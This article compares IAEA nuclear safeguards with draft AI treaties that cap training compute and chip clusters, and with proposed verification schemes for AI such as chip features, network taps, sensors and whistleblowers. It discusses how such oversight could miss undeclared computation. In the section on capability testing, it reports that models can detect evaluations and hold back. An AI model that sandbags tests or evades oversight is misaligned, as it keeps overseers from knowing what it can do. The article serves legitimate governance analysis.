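Accounting is the main safeguard, but the model agreement adds "containment and surveillance". Inspectors put a tamper-indicating seal on a container after measuring its contents. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they do not have to measure everything again. Cameras watch areas such as the pond where a reactor's used fuel cools, and would record a crane lifting out a fuel assembly at an unusual time. Seals and cameras do not stop a theft, but they make it harder to carry one out unnoticed between inspections.

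During a routine inspection, inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, check that the instruments work, make their own measurements and take samples for analysis. They normally give between a day's and a week's notice, depending on the material, but some visits may come without warning.

The model agreement limits inspections quite tightly. Routine inspectors may go only to agreed points in a plant and may not operate the equipment. The state can send escorts as long as they do not delay the work. It can also object to an individual inspector, in which case the agency must propose another. Each year, routine inspections of a reactor can take at most 50 inspector-days, and a site with no more than 5 kg of plutonium, or an equivalent amount of uranium, gets at most one routine inspection. If the agency thinks it needs to see more, it can seek a special inspection, but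 it must first consult the state, which must agree to any extra access. If the state refuses, the Board of Governors can call on it to act when the matter is essential and urgent.

Environmental sampling is better suited to finding undeclared material and activities. Inspectors wipe walls, floors and equipment with cloths, and laboratories examine the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can show how highly enriched the uranium is, even if the enrichment machines were removed long ago. The IAEA's Director General has reported that inspectors found uranium particles this way at three undeclared sites in Iran.

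### Correct but incomplete

A state's declaration is correct if the material it lists is really there, in the form and quantity stated, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a government declares 500 kg of plutonium at one plant and inspectors account for all of it within the limits of measurement, the declaration is correct. But it is incomplete if the government also runs a secret second plant, and more accurate measurements at the first plant would not reveal the second.

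The standard agreement has always applied to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including undeclared material, but in practice the agency concentrated on the places it knew about. In the early 1990s it discovered undeclared nuclear work, including in Iraq, and began to look for ways to also check whether states had declared everything. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state can choose to accept. States that accept it report on more of their nuclear activity, including uranium mines and material exempt from ordinary safeguards.

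The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", which can include places outside the usual inspection points. They can enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes within two, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Inspectors used this access 183 times in 2018, out of 3,011 verification visits, so most of their work was still checking material that states had already declared.

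The agency's conclusion about a state depends on whether it has verified that the state's declarations are complete as well as correct. According to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2024, and 137 of them also had Additional Protocols. It concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in only 75. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, gave the same number in a 2026 statement and added that the agency was still evaluating 63 other states with both agreements. For those states, the agency concludes only that declared material remained in peaceful use. This doesn't mean it suspects them, since proving that something doesn't exist anywhere in a country takes years of information, and the agency acknowledges in its glossary that absolute assurance is impossible.

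### From the inspector to the Security Council

An inspector who finds a breach reports it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member countries and meets five times a year, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. Countries with the most advanced nuclear technology get seats by designation, and the full membership elects the others. Two thirds of the Board must attend, and most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, so 13 votes would be enough at a meeting with the minimum of 24 members.

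If the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it calls on the state to correct the breach. The Statute also requires the Board to report the breach to all members of the agency, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

Under the model agreement, the Board may go to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, even without proof of diversion. It must first give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it. If the Board needed proof, a government could protect itself by keeping inspectors out and losing the records.

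The agency's own penalties are light. The Board can cut off nuclear assistance, which has little effect on a country that receives none, and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The full membership can suspend a persistent offender's rights by a two-thirds vote. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Those five are also the countries that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. Iraq, North Korea and Iran have all gone through this process, with very different results.

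### Mummies, paintings and pottery

The agency's task of promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology extends to culture. Conservators use gamma rays to kill the insects, fungi and bacteria that eat old wood, paper and cloth. The rays pass through an object without making it radioactive. The IAEA's *Nuclear Science Preserves Art* describes how churches and museums send books, furniture, musical instruments and mummies to irradiation facilities, such as one in Bucharest. The mummy of the pharaoh Ramses II is the best-known case. The International Irradiation Association (2026), a trade body, counts more than 50,000 treated cultural objects. It says irradiation leaves no toxic residue and conservators can handle the object straight afterwards. However, too high a dose can weaken paper, and the agency has published guidance on best practice.

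Researchers also use radiation to examine works of art without damaging them. The IAEA's *Studying and Preserving Cultural Heritage Using Nuclear Science and Technology* mentions drawings hidden under paint and forgeries that nobody had spotted by eye. Modern Diplomacy's *X-rays Help to Uncover Who Painted a Centuries-old Masterpiece in Albania* (2019) describes this kind of work on a portrait of Saint George. The elements and isotopes in an object can help show where and when someone made it.

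None of these uses needs the agency's permission as a cultural use, and its inspectors never deal with most of them. Safeguards apply to a short list of materials, essentially uranium, plutonium and thorium. Facilities that treat artefacts usually get their gamma rays from cobalt-60, which is not on the list because nobody can make a nuclear explosive from it. An X-ray tube contains no nuclear material. A museum may still need a radiation-safety licence from its own government to protect staff and visitors.

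Some heritage work depends on safeguarded reactors, which produce cobalt-60 and supply the neutrons that some laboratories use to analyse pigments or pottery. Inspectors count the fuel in these reactors, and the count is the same whether the neutrons hit a Renaissance painting or a sample of steel, so the agency has no reason to ask whether the painting is important.

Potters have long used uranium to colour glazes, and the model agreement lists ceramics, along with alloys, as a non-nuclear use for which safeguards can end. The state and the agency must first agree that nobody could practicably recover the uranium. If somebody could, the state can ask for an exemption instead, but it must put the material back under safeguards before anyone processes or stores it with safeguarded material. Safeguards end because the uranium is out of reach, so the pot's artistic merit doesn't matter. A film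 studio would also benefit from rules that ignore artistic merit, if AI had an ingredient that inspectors could count.

The agency judges whether a project is worthwhile when a member asks for its help. Article XI of the Statute requires the Board to consider the project's usefulness, its technical feasibility and whether the country could pay for it without assistance. But when the agency examines a reactor's design for safeguards, Article XII allows it to consider only military use, health and safety, and whether inspectors will be able to do their work. Brazil's nuclear research institute in São Paulo has worked with the IAEA for more than 15 years on treating artworks and public archives, and has to make a case for the help it receives. A museum that paid for its own irradiation would not have to show the agency that its manuscripts were worth saving.

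## What would an arms-control treaty on AI forbid?

Controlling AI the way the IAEA controls nuclear material requires something that can be counted. Most draft treaties therefore limit how much computation may go into training a model and how many specialised chips may be kept together unsupervised. They barely mention scripts, dubbing or games. Such a treaty would affect a film studio mainly through the new models its suppliers could no longer train, but also through the studio's own graphics cards.

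### Two drafts against superintelligence

The fullest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares most of its wording but would create a different agency and ban more research. Below, "the coalition draft" means the first text, which puts a coalition led by the United States and China in charge, and "the annotated draft" means the second.

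Both drafts define artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the drafts legally presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. The presumption would apply to a studio that trained a video model above the limits without permission, even if it only wanted to generate better crowd scenes.

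The halt would have no end date, and Scher and colleagues think it could last decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### Limits on training

Both drafts prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who plans a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it beforehand and get approval, while runs below 10²² are unsupervised. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which includes fine-tuning and all further training of models that existed before the agreement.

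A standard estimate shows what these numbers allow. In a dense language model, which uses all its parameters (essentially its weights) on every piece of text, each parameter takes part in about six calculations per token, a token being a word or part of a word. Two of the six produce the model's prediction and four work out how to improve it. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

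Training a translation model for a minority language, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text, would take about 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, just over 1% of the reporting threshold. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, one H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, would train it in about a day and a half. A large general-purpose model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is six times the ceiling, and both drafts would ban it.

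If the translators made their model ten times larger and trained it on ten times as much text, perhaps to cover a whole family of languages, they would need 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is in the range that requires permission. Under the coalition draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The developer must also give the coalition's staff access to all the training data. A broadcaster serving Tibetan exiles in Europe would need a Chinese inspector's written approval to train a model of that size. Under the annotated draft, an international agency decides, and the run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although it can extend that period as often as it likes.

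Most existing creative tools would remain available. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those with public weights. They also want data centres to keep running commercial services such as the then-current ChatGPT. Our studio could keep using and adapting its writing assistant and dubbing software. It could train an existing model of 100 billion parameters on about 17 billion more tokens before needing permission, and about 167 billion before reaching the ban, both far more than one actor's recordings would provide.

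The treaty would restrict new tools more than existing ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer could not lawfully repeat it. Algorithms have improved since then, but a studio's best writing assistant might for many years be the one it had when the treaty took effect, with small updates for new slang and names.

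### The studio's graphics cards

Both drafts also bar owners from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together without supervision. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, governments must register all larger clusters, called "covered chip clusters", and gather them into facilities open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴, so the limit leaves hobbyists room to experiment while keeping a secret laboratory from getting far.

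This rule is unlikely to affect people who play games, and Scher and colleagues remark that nobody will exceed the limit with a few old consoles, but a visual-effects studio might. The definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors and can extend to hardware built for other purposes if someone could repurpose it for AI. Suppose a studio renders its effects on 30 graphics cards, each with a third of the speed of an H100 and 48 gigabytes of memory. The annotated draft would not cover them, because their combined speed equals that of only 10 H100s. But the coalition draft also counts memory, to make it harder to spread illegal training over many small clusters, and the studio's 1,440 gigabytes would exceed its limit of 1,280.

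The studio would keep ownership of its cards but would probably have to move them to a larger, monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too onerous, since companies already rent computing power in a similar way. The rules would still be inconvenient, because moving a card would require 14 days' notice and the coalition's approval, and a broken card would count as a working one until its destruction was certified. Owners of small clusters would have time to prepare, because the detailed timetable allows up to two years to find clusters with fewer than 100 H100s, although the article itself sets a 120-day deadline.

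The effect on the next generation of graphics chips is harder to predict. Both drafts restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips, and recent graphics cards for games contain circuits for the matrix multiplication that AI depends on. Scher and colleagues would distinguish AI chips partly by their large, very fast memory, which gaming cards generally lack. Nobody has written the annex, but one that used this test could exempt gaming chips.

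Countries outside the treaty would face stricter limits. By default, they could not buy AI chips at all. Parties would also need authorisation to sell them ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the main processors in practically every current console and phone. If the rule applies to chips inside finished products, an international body might have to approve shipments of the next PlayStation to these countries.

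### Restricted research

Limits on compute alone would not work for long, because better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computation. The two drafts therefore also restrict research, which is where they differ most.

The coalition draft restricts work that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine checks on compliance. It encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. These examples don't include cultural uses, but the list isn't exhaustive, and software that removes scratches from old newsreels would very likely qualify.

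The annotated draft has no such exception. It restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make models more capable or AI more efficient. Those methods explicitly include selecting training data and designing tokenisers, which divide text into tokens. Both matter greatly for small languages. A tokeniser designed around English may cut an Amharic word into many fragments, which makes the model slower and often worse in Amharic. A linguist who designed a better tokeniser could be doing restricted research, and so could a programmer who found a way to train models on home computers, which would help a poor community trying to preserve its language.

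The agency would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must prohibit. Both drafts also forbid teaching or publishing prohibited research, so the treaty would limit what people may write as well as what they may build. Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear secrecy law as a precedent and acknowledge that its constitutionality remains unresolved. In 1979 the US government sued to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

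### Who could make an exception for culture

Both drafts allow exceptions to the training limits, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. The listed exceptions cover safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and others are possible for activities that the head of the agency considers safe. A government could request an exception for, say, a public model of endangered languages, and approval would depend on who decides the request.

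In the coalition draft, the Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China. A technical body under the Council can grant exceptions, but either country can veto them. The annotated draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a general conference in which every party has a vote. The agency's council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. An exception needs a two-thirds majority, or ten votes if everyone takes part, so no single government could block one for the language model. A country without much AI of its own would presumably prefer this arrangement. Scher and colleagues favour the smaller council because it can act faster and because they doubt any agreement would work without both the United States and China.

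Exceptions could also shrink, because the head of either agency could tighten the training limits at once in an emergency. The change would need the council's approval to last beyond 30 days.

A state that disliked the results could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, including the studio's cards if they counted as a large cluster. As a last resort, both drafts also allow sabotage, seizure and military strikes against facilities that a party credibly believes are being used to build superintelligence. This applies in countries that have left or never joined.

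### A harsher cap and a looser one

Before either draft, Miotti (2023) proposed a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, calling it the "Moratorium Threshold", and set a lower "Danger Threshold" at 10²¹. Our translation model is below both, though it would cross the lower one if its makers trained it on ten times as much text. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the two thresholds would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as independent audits. The Danger Threshold is very low by current standards. GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to keep a story consistent for more than a page, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train.

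Miotti would ban developing, possessing or using systems above the cap. The relevant article makes no exception for models that already exist. If our studio's writing assistant had taken 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the studio would have to give it up, and a translator with an open-weight copy on a laptop would also be violating the ban.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a far looser scheme with four institutions. National regulators would examine the largest training runs and might eventually have to approve them in advance. An international agency would harmonise the national rules and monitor compliance. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would deny the most advanced AI chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant. Finally, the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint project with companies.

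Scrutiny would start at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the threshold would rise over time so that it covered only a few models. Even the large model in the example uses only 6% of that. Belfield would also exempt small-scale computing and non-AI chips, and estimates that the controlled chips are less than 1% of high-end chips. The scheme doesn't aim to stop AI from advancing, and its agency would promote AI as well as police it, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. A ministry of culture could plausibly ask the agency for help. A studio in a country without approved regulation would be worse off, because its local data centres could not buy the newest chips.

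| Proposal | Translation model (1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP) | Large model (6 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | Creative tools already in use | Graphics chips for games and film |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coalition draft | Free to train | Banned | Allowed, with further training capped at 10²³ FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100s, by speed or memory, go to monitored sites |
| Annotated draft | Free to train | Banned | Allowed, with the same cap | As above, but by speed alone |
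| Miotti | Free to train | Banned | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Governments report large concentrations of powerful chips |
| Belfield | Free to train | No extra scrutiny below 10²⁶ FLOP | Unaffected | Mostly unaffected |

### Bans on particular uses

Some campaigners would rather ban specific dangers than limit AI as a whole. In September 2025, a group that included Nobel laureates and former heads of government launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December.

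The call is an appeal and sets no compute limits, so its effect on culture would depend on what governments chose to ban. A ban on AI helping people build biological weapons would not affect a film studio. If governments banned AI that passes itself off as human, they would have to decide whether the ban covered an audiobook in a cloned voice, and whether a label would be enough to exempt it.

A July 2026 conference of more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and AI company staff, produced the narrower Rome Declaration. According to Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, the declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the command, control and launch of nuclear weapons, so that humans keep meaningful control. Such a treaty would apply to a handful of governments and leave every civilian use alone,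 even if a film studio had bought the same model as a missile command.

The declaration also recommends measures against AI systems that improve themselves automatically when nobody can monitor and halt them. These measures would affect AI companies and could delay the studio's next writing assistant, but they are separate from the proposed nuclear treaty.

### The case for a halt, and the case against

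Scher and colleagues admit that under their agreement the world would forgo useful AI, companies would lose money, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think that developers are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable.

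The 10% figure is contestable. In the 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most put it lower. But the argument depends less on the exact figure than on whether a halt would work and whether something cheaper would be enough, since societies spend heavily to prevent disasters that are much smaller and much less likely.

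One less demanding alternative to a long halt is to wait for clearer signs of danger. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a limit based on its abilities would come too late. Another is to build defences, as societies do against most dangerous technologies. They think that some AI-enabled attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, would be cheap to mount and almost impossible to defend against. A third is a short pause in which AI systems do the alignment research, which would mean trusting systems whose reliability is in doubt. These replies show that the alternatives could fail, but they offer weaker evidence that a halt lasting decades would succeed. The drafts' provisions for military strikes suggest that the drafters also doubt it would.

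Scher and colleagues' defence of the research ban is stronger, and it matters for people who make things at home. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cluster 27 times smaller could do the same work after three years, so a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to little more than half of one. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary personal computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. On this view, a few thousand researchers should lose some freedom now to avoid restrictions on everyone who owns a good graphics card.

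Critics also worry that the agreement would help authoritarian governments, because it gathers computing power in known places and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that an uncontrolled race could leave the most powerful technology in history in the hands of one to ten people. That may be right about superintelligence, but it doesn't help the Tibetan broadcaster, who still needs Beijing's consent for a model that is nowhere near superintelligent.

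The drafts' lenience towards existing tools may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues left the use of trained models largely free because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. They warned that if models became able to automate a substantial part of AI development, an agreement would need more intrusive controls that also covered their use. In the conference version, published in July 2026, they still thought their plan would work if governments adopted it at once. Later that month, Clarke reports, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders declared that they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, a treaty signed now could not exempt a studio's writing assistant, because the model that drafts its screenplays may also be able to design new AI models.

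## Could inspectors check AI as they check nuclear material?

Inspectors could count the AI chips in a data centre and, with equipment still in development, could probably estimate how much computation the chips had done. They could not measure a model's danger the way they can weigh plutonium, and they could not detect a model running on somebody's own computer. They would miss much creative work with AI, because it happens on such computers or uses too little computation to show up in a data centre's totals.

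### What there is to count

Making a frontier model takes chips, data and skilled people, and the product is a file of weights. Chips are the most like uranium, because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fewer than two dozen factories could produce advanced chips as of 2023. Belfield argues that the chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps depend on one to three companies, whereas each good that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

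Chips are harder to trace than uranium, though, because they give off no radiation for a border guard to detect and leave no telltale dust. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Inspectors also need to know how a chip has been used, not just where it is. Plutonium still in storage has not been made into a bomb, but a chip still in its rack could have been used last week to render a crowd scene or train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not tell which by looking at it.

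Model weights are even harder to account for, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft as it would with plutonium. The largest models fill terabytes, which Ansari notes may make copying them somewhat easier to spot. Training data and algorithms also take up very little space, and electricity has too many other uses to be a good measure of AI activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore bases its scheme on accounting for what AI chips do.

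Inspectors cannot track skills as they track nuclear material, but this matters less than it might seem, because the IAEA does not inventory what physicists know either. A large skilled workforce can help inspectors, since any member might report a breach. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

Ownership is a bigger difference. A state that signs a safeguards agreement answers for the nuclear plants on its territory, but most frontier models are built by private companies, whose rivals would like to steal their weights and algorithms. There are few such companies, and Belfield thinks international rules could concentrate on five to ten. But one company often rents chips from another to serve customers in a third country, so inspectors who found a breach might not know whether to blame the owner of the chips,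 the customer or a government behind them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring owners and host governments to report breaches, so that failing to report one would itself be a sign of complicity.

### Which of the IAEA's tools transfer

The IAEA gets its evidence from states' reports, its own inspections, and other sources such as news reports and governments' tips about one another. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) covers 24 tools the agency uses to gather this evidence and looks for AI counterparts to each, both for developing models and for computing hardware. Krawec judged how complex each counterpart would be to build, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it and how soon it could start. The article uses three tools to show the range.

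The agency's database of public information did best in Krawec's assessment. Its software gathers news, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and ranks them by relevance. Analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries for the countries they follow. An AI version could track new models, patents and chip shipments. Krawec rates its feasibility as high because an independent research group could build it without anyone's permission.

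Voluntary reporting fell in the middle. Some states give the IAEA information they don't have to, such as details of trade in uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly when the rules require only a yearly report. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. They could add known cases of misuse, but they could also stop reporting at any time.

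Krawec gives a low rating to the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear plant records all its material by type, quantity, form and location. A data centre could make a similar list of its chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems and submit it in confidence. This would not be technically difficult, but no international body has the power to demand it.

These ratings reflect how soon work could start, and ranking the options by their usefulness to a treaty would almost reverse the order. A database of public information might show that a company is building a data centre, but seldom what happens inside. An inventory would give inspectors something to check, as a plutonium plant's books do. A treaty could also create the authority that Krawec finds missing, so the low rating is a weak reason to exclude inventories.

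Some of the IAEA's other methods would need little change. Data centres already have security cameras, and Baker and colleagues suggest making them tamper-evident like the agency's. They also suggest that inspectors visit during construction, as the IAEA's do, to check for hidden rooms.

Environmental sampling does not adapt well to AI. The closest substitute is monitoring electricity use, since training a large model draws a lot of power for weeks. Inspectors can tell from a particle of uranium how enriched it is, but they could learn from electricity readings only that large machines are running. Ansari points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and it presumably cannot distinguish training from rendering a film's effects either. Nobody has published an estimate of how many false alarms this method would produce.

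### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues studied how inspectors could combine such methods. Their scheme covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. It adapts an IAEA framework and requires a declaration to be, in the agency's terms, both correct and complete. Inspectors must establish that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres are hidden.

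The paper describes six "layers", each a set of similar methods that could cover all four parts by itself, so one layer may catch a breach that another misses.

| Layer | What it is meant to show | Readiness in July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code, data and model produced a result, through records that the chip signs | Some chips have early versions, but these are probably not secure enough |
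| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Could go on existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, with repeats of sample work | Whether power use and similar readings fit the declared work, and whether its results are reproducible | Could go on existing chips, but some technical problems are unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Breaches that employees choose to report | Ready to set up, with unclear reliability |
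| Interviews with employees | Breaches that employees reveal unintentionally, for example through inconsistent answers | Simple and familiar, with unclear reliability |
| National intelligence | Breaches that a government's own spies or intercepts uncover | Established, but other countries find the evidence hard to check |

With the third layer, inspectors would first test the company's account of its work. During training, the company saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat that part of the training on chips they trust and compare the results. This can confirm declared work but cannot reveal work the company left out. To look for that, inspectors use the sensors to estimate the site's total computation, then subtract the declared jobs. This calculation resembles the one for "material unaccounted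 for" at a plutonium plant and has the same weakness.

Suppose a data centre has 5,000 H100 chips and inspectors check a period of 100 days. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the most the site could do is:

5,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, they could miss about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared computation, twice the ceiling on a single training run in the two draft treaties against superintelligence. Real jobs run below full speed, so inspectors would also have to know how efficient each one should be. Baker and colleagues expect sensors and taps to suit agreements that allow a substantial margin of error, but warn that such margins become less acceptable as AI needs less computation to reach the same ability.

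Security features inside the chips would leave a smaller margin, because they record the work directly. But the same chip would have to run the work and check it, and a state might not trust a chip that its rival had designed. If the features were flawed, owners might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Overall, Baker and colleagues judged in July 2025 that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation, depending on how many people knew of a breach and how loyal they were. They judged that states could not yet rely on the three technical layers against a determined opponent. Little money was going into the problem. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider group of hardware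 measures.

### What hardware can already show

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, gives a similar but more detailed picture. It draws on research from 2022 to 2026 and covers 20 measures that work through hardware or access to it. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Ansari rates each measure as deployable now, near-term, in need of research or speculative. Ansari made these ratings alone from the literature, without a panel of experts.

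Measures that are ready now include on-site inspections, export controls and the billing records of cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Those records show which chips a customer used and for how long. Software can also identify types of computing job from their use of power, memory and networks. In one set of tests it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

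Inspectors may soon be able to check where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip uses a secret key to reply, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from no more than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. The method would help inspectors confirm that chips sold to a data centre in Norway are still in northern Europe, but it would not show what the chips were doing.

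A meter inside the chip that counts its calculations would be far more useful for a treaty that caps training compute, but it still needs research. Ansari quotes an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the meter, so a project that began today would finish between 2032 and 2034. Governments can require such a meter only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, which Ansari expects to remain the case until some time between 2032 and 2036.

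Ansari finds this mismatch throughout the taxonomy. The measures that treaty inspectors most need are generally the least mature, with on-site inspection the main exception. But the paper sets a realistic standard for these measures. A chip's protections don't have to be unbreakable if an attack on them leaves evidence, which is also how an IAEA seal works.

Some proposed enforcement measures go well beyond the IAEA's powers. The agency cannot switch off a reactor remotely, but engineers have proposed chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep working. In one version, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, so a rendering job that usually takes two days would take 200. Ansari doubts that many countries would let a foreign body have such control over their computers.

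The taxonomy leaves out whistleblowers and interviews because they are not hardware. Baker and colleagues consider them among the options most ready for use, so an inspectorate could have somewhat more to work with at the start than Ansari's ratings suggest.

### Computation is not capability

Inspectors could not determine what a model can do even from a perfect record of every calculation. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, considers this the point at which the comparison with the IAEA fails. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI abilities have no physical equivalent. A model that carries out a cyberattack in a test shows that it can, but a failed test is inconclusive because the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Rost cites research in which models detected that they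 were under evaluation with up to 80% accuracy. Unlike inspecting a centrifuge, judging a very capable model may also require abilities close to its own.

The amount of computation is also an unreliable guide. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, and a count of training compute excludes the computation done when the model is used.

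Belfield replies that governments can learn how much computation a company plans to use before the model exists, so they can single out very large runs for closer scrutiny and test those models as they develop. Under this approach, governments would judge the models by the test results, not by the amount of computation.

Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking compliance with a limit and choosing the limit, two problems that are combined in the objection. Inspectors can confirm that a company used less computation than a treaty allows even if experts disagree about whether the limit is sensible. They can also make tests more informative by confirming that the model a company submitted is the one its customers are using. For Baker and colleagues, the purpose of verification would be to show governments what the newest models can do early enough to prepare defences. They don't expect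 it to hold any particular ability back for ever.

These are good defences of a treaty that limits computation. The IAEA also relies on a stand-in, since its inspectors count plutonium rather than look for finished bombs. But 8 kg of plutonium will be about as useful to a bomb-maker in 2040 as it is now, while the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. A treaty that banned particular abilities instead would depend on the tests, and in that case Rost's objection has no good answer yet.

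### The argument over the nuclear analogy

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" had critics from the start. Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, that AI is too different from nuclear technology. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials, and inspectors can detect even tiny traces of them. AI is software with uses throughout society, and developers increasingly publish it for anyone to use. Afina and Lewis also saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. They preferred staged approval of AI products, as for medicines in the United States, and an international scientific body like the UN's climate panel.

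Belfield accepts that a finished model is intangible but says that making one takes physical resources. If the growth of the early 2020s continued, a frontier training run in 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply. Belfield expected evidence to come from government institutes that test new models. Belfield also defends the IAEA's record, but this answers other critics, since Afina and Lewis called its safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s.

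Belfield is more convincing about how companies make frontier models, and Afina and Lewis about how people use them. Inspectors could hardly overlook a building that draws 5 gigawatts, but they could easily miss a laptop with a translation model on it. The evidence of danger has also grown since 2023. Rost reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found models completing cybersecurity tasks that would normally require an expert with more than ten years' experience. That is a serious risk, though well short of proof that AI could end humanity. Belfield's plan would also be much less attractive, as Belfield admits, if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of chips.

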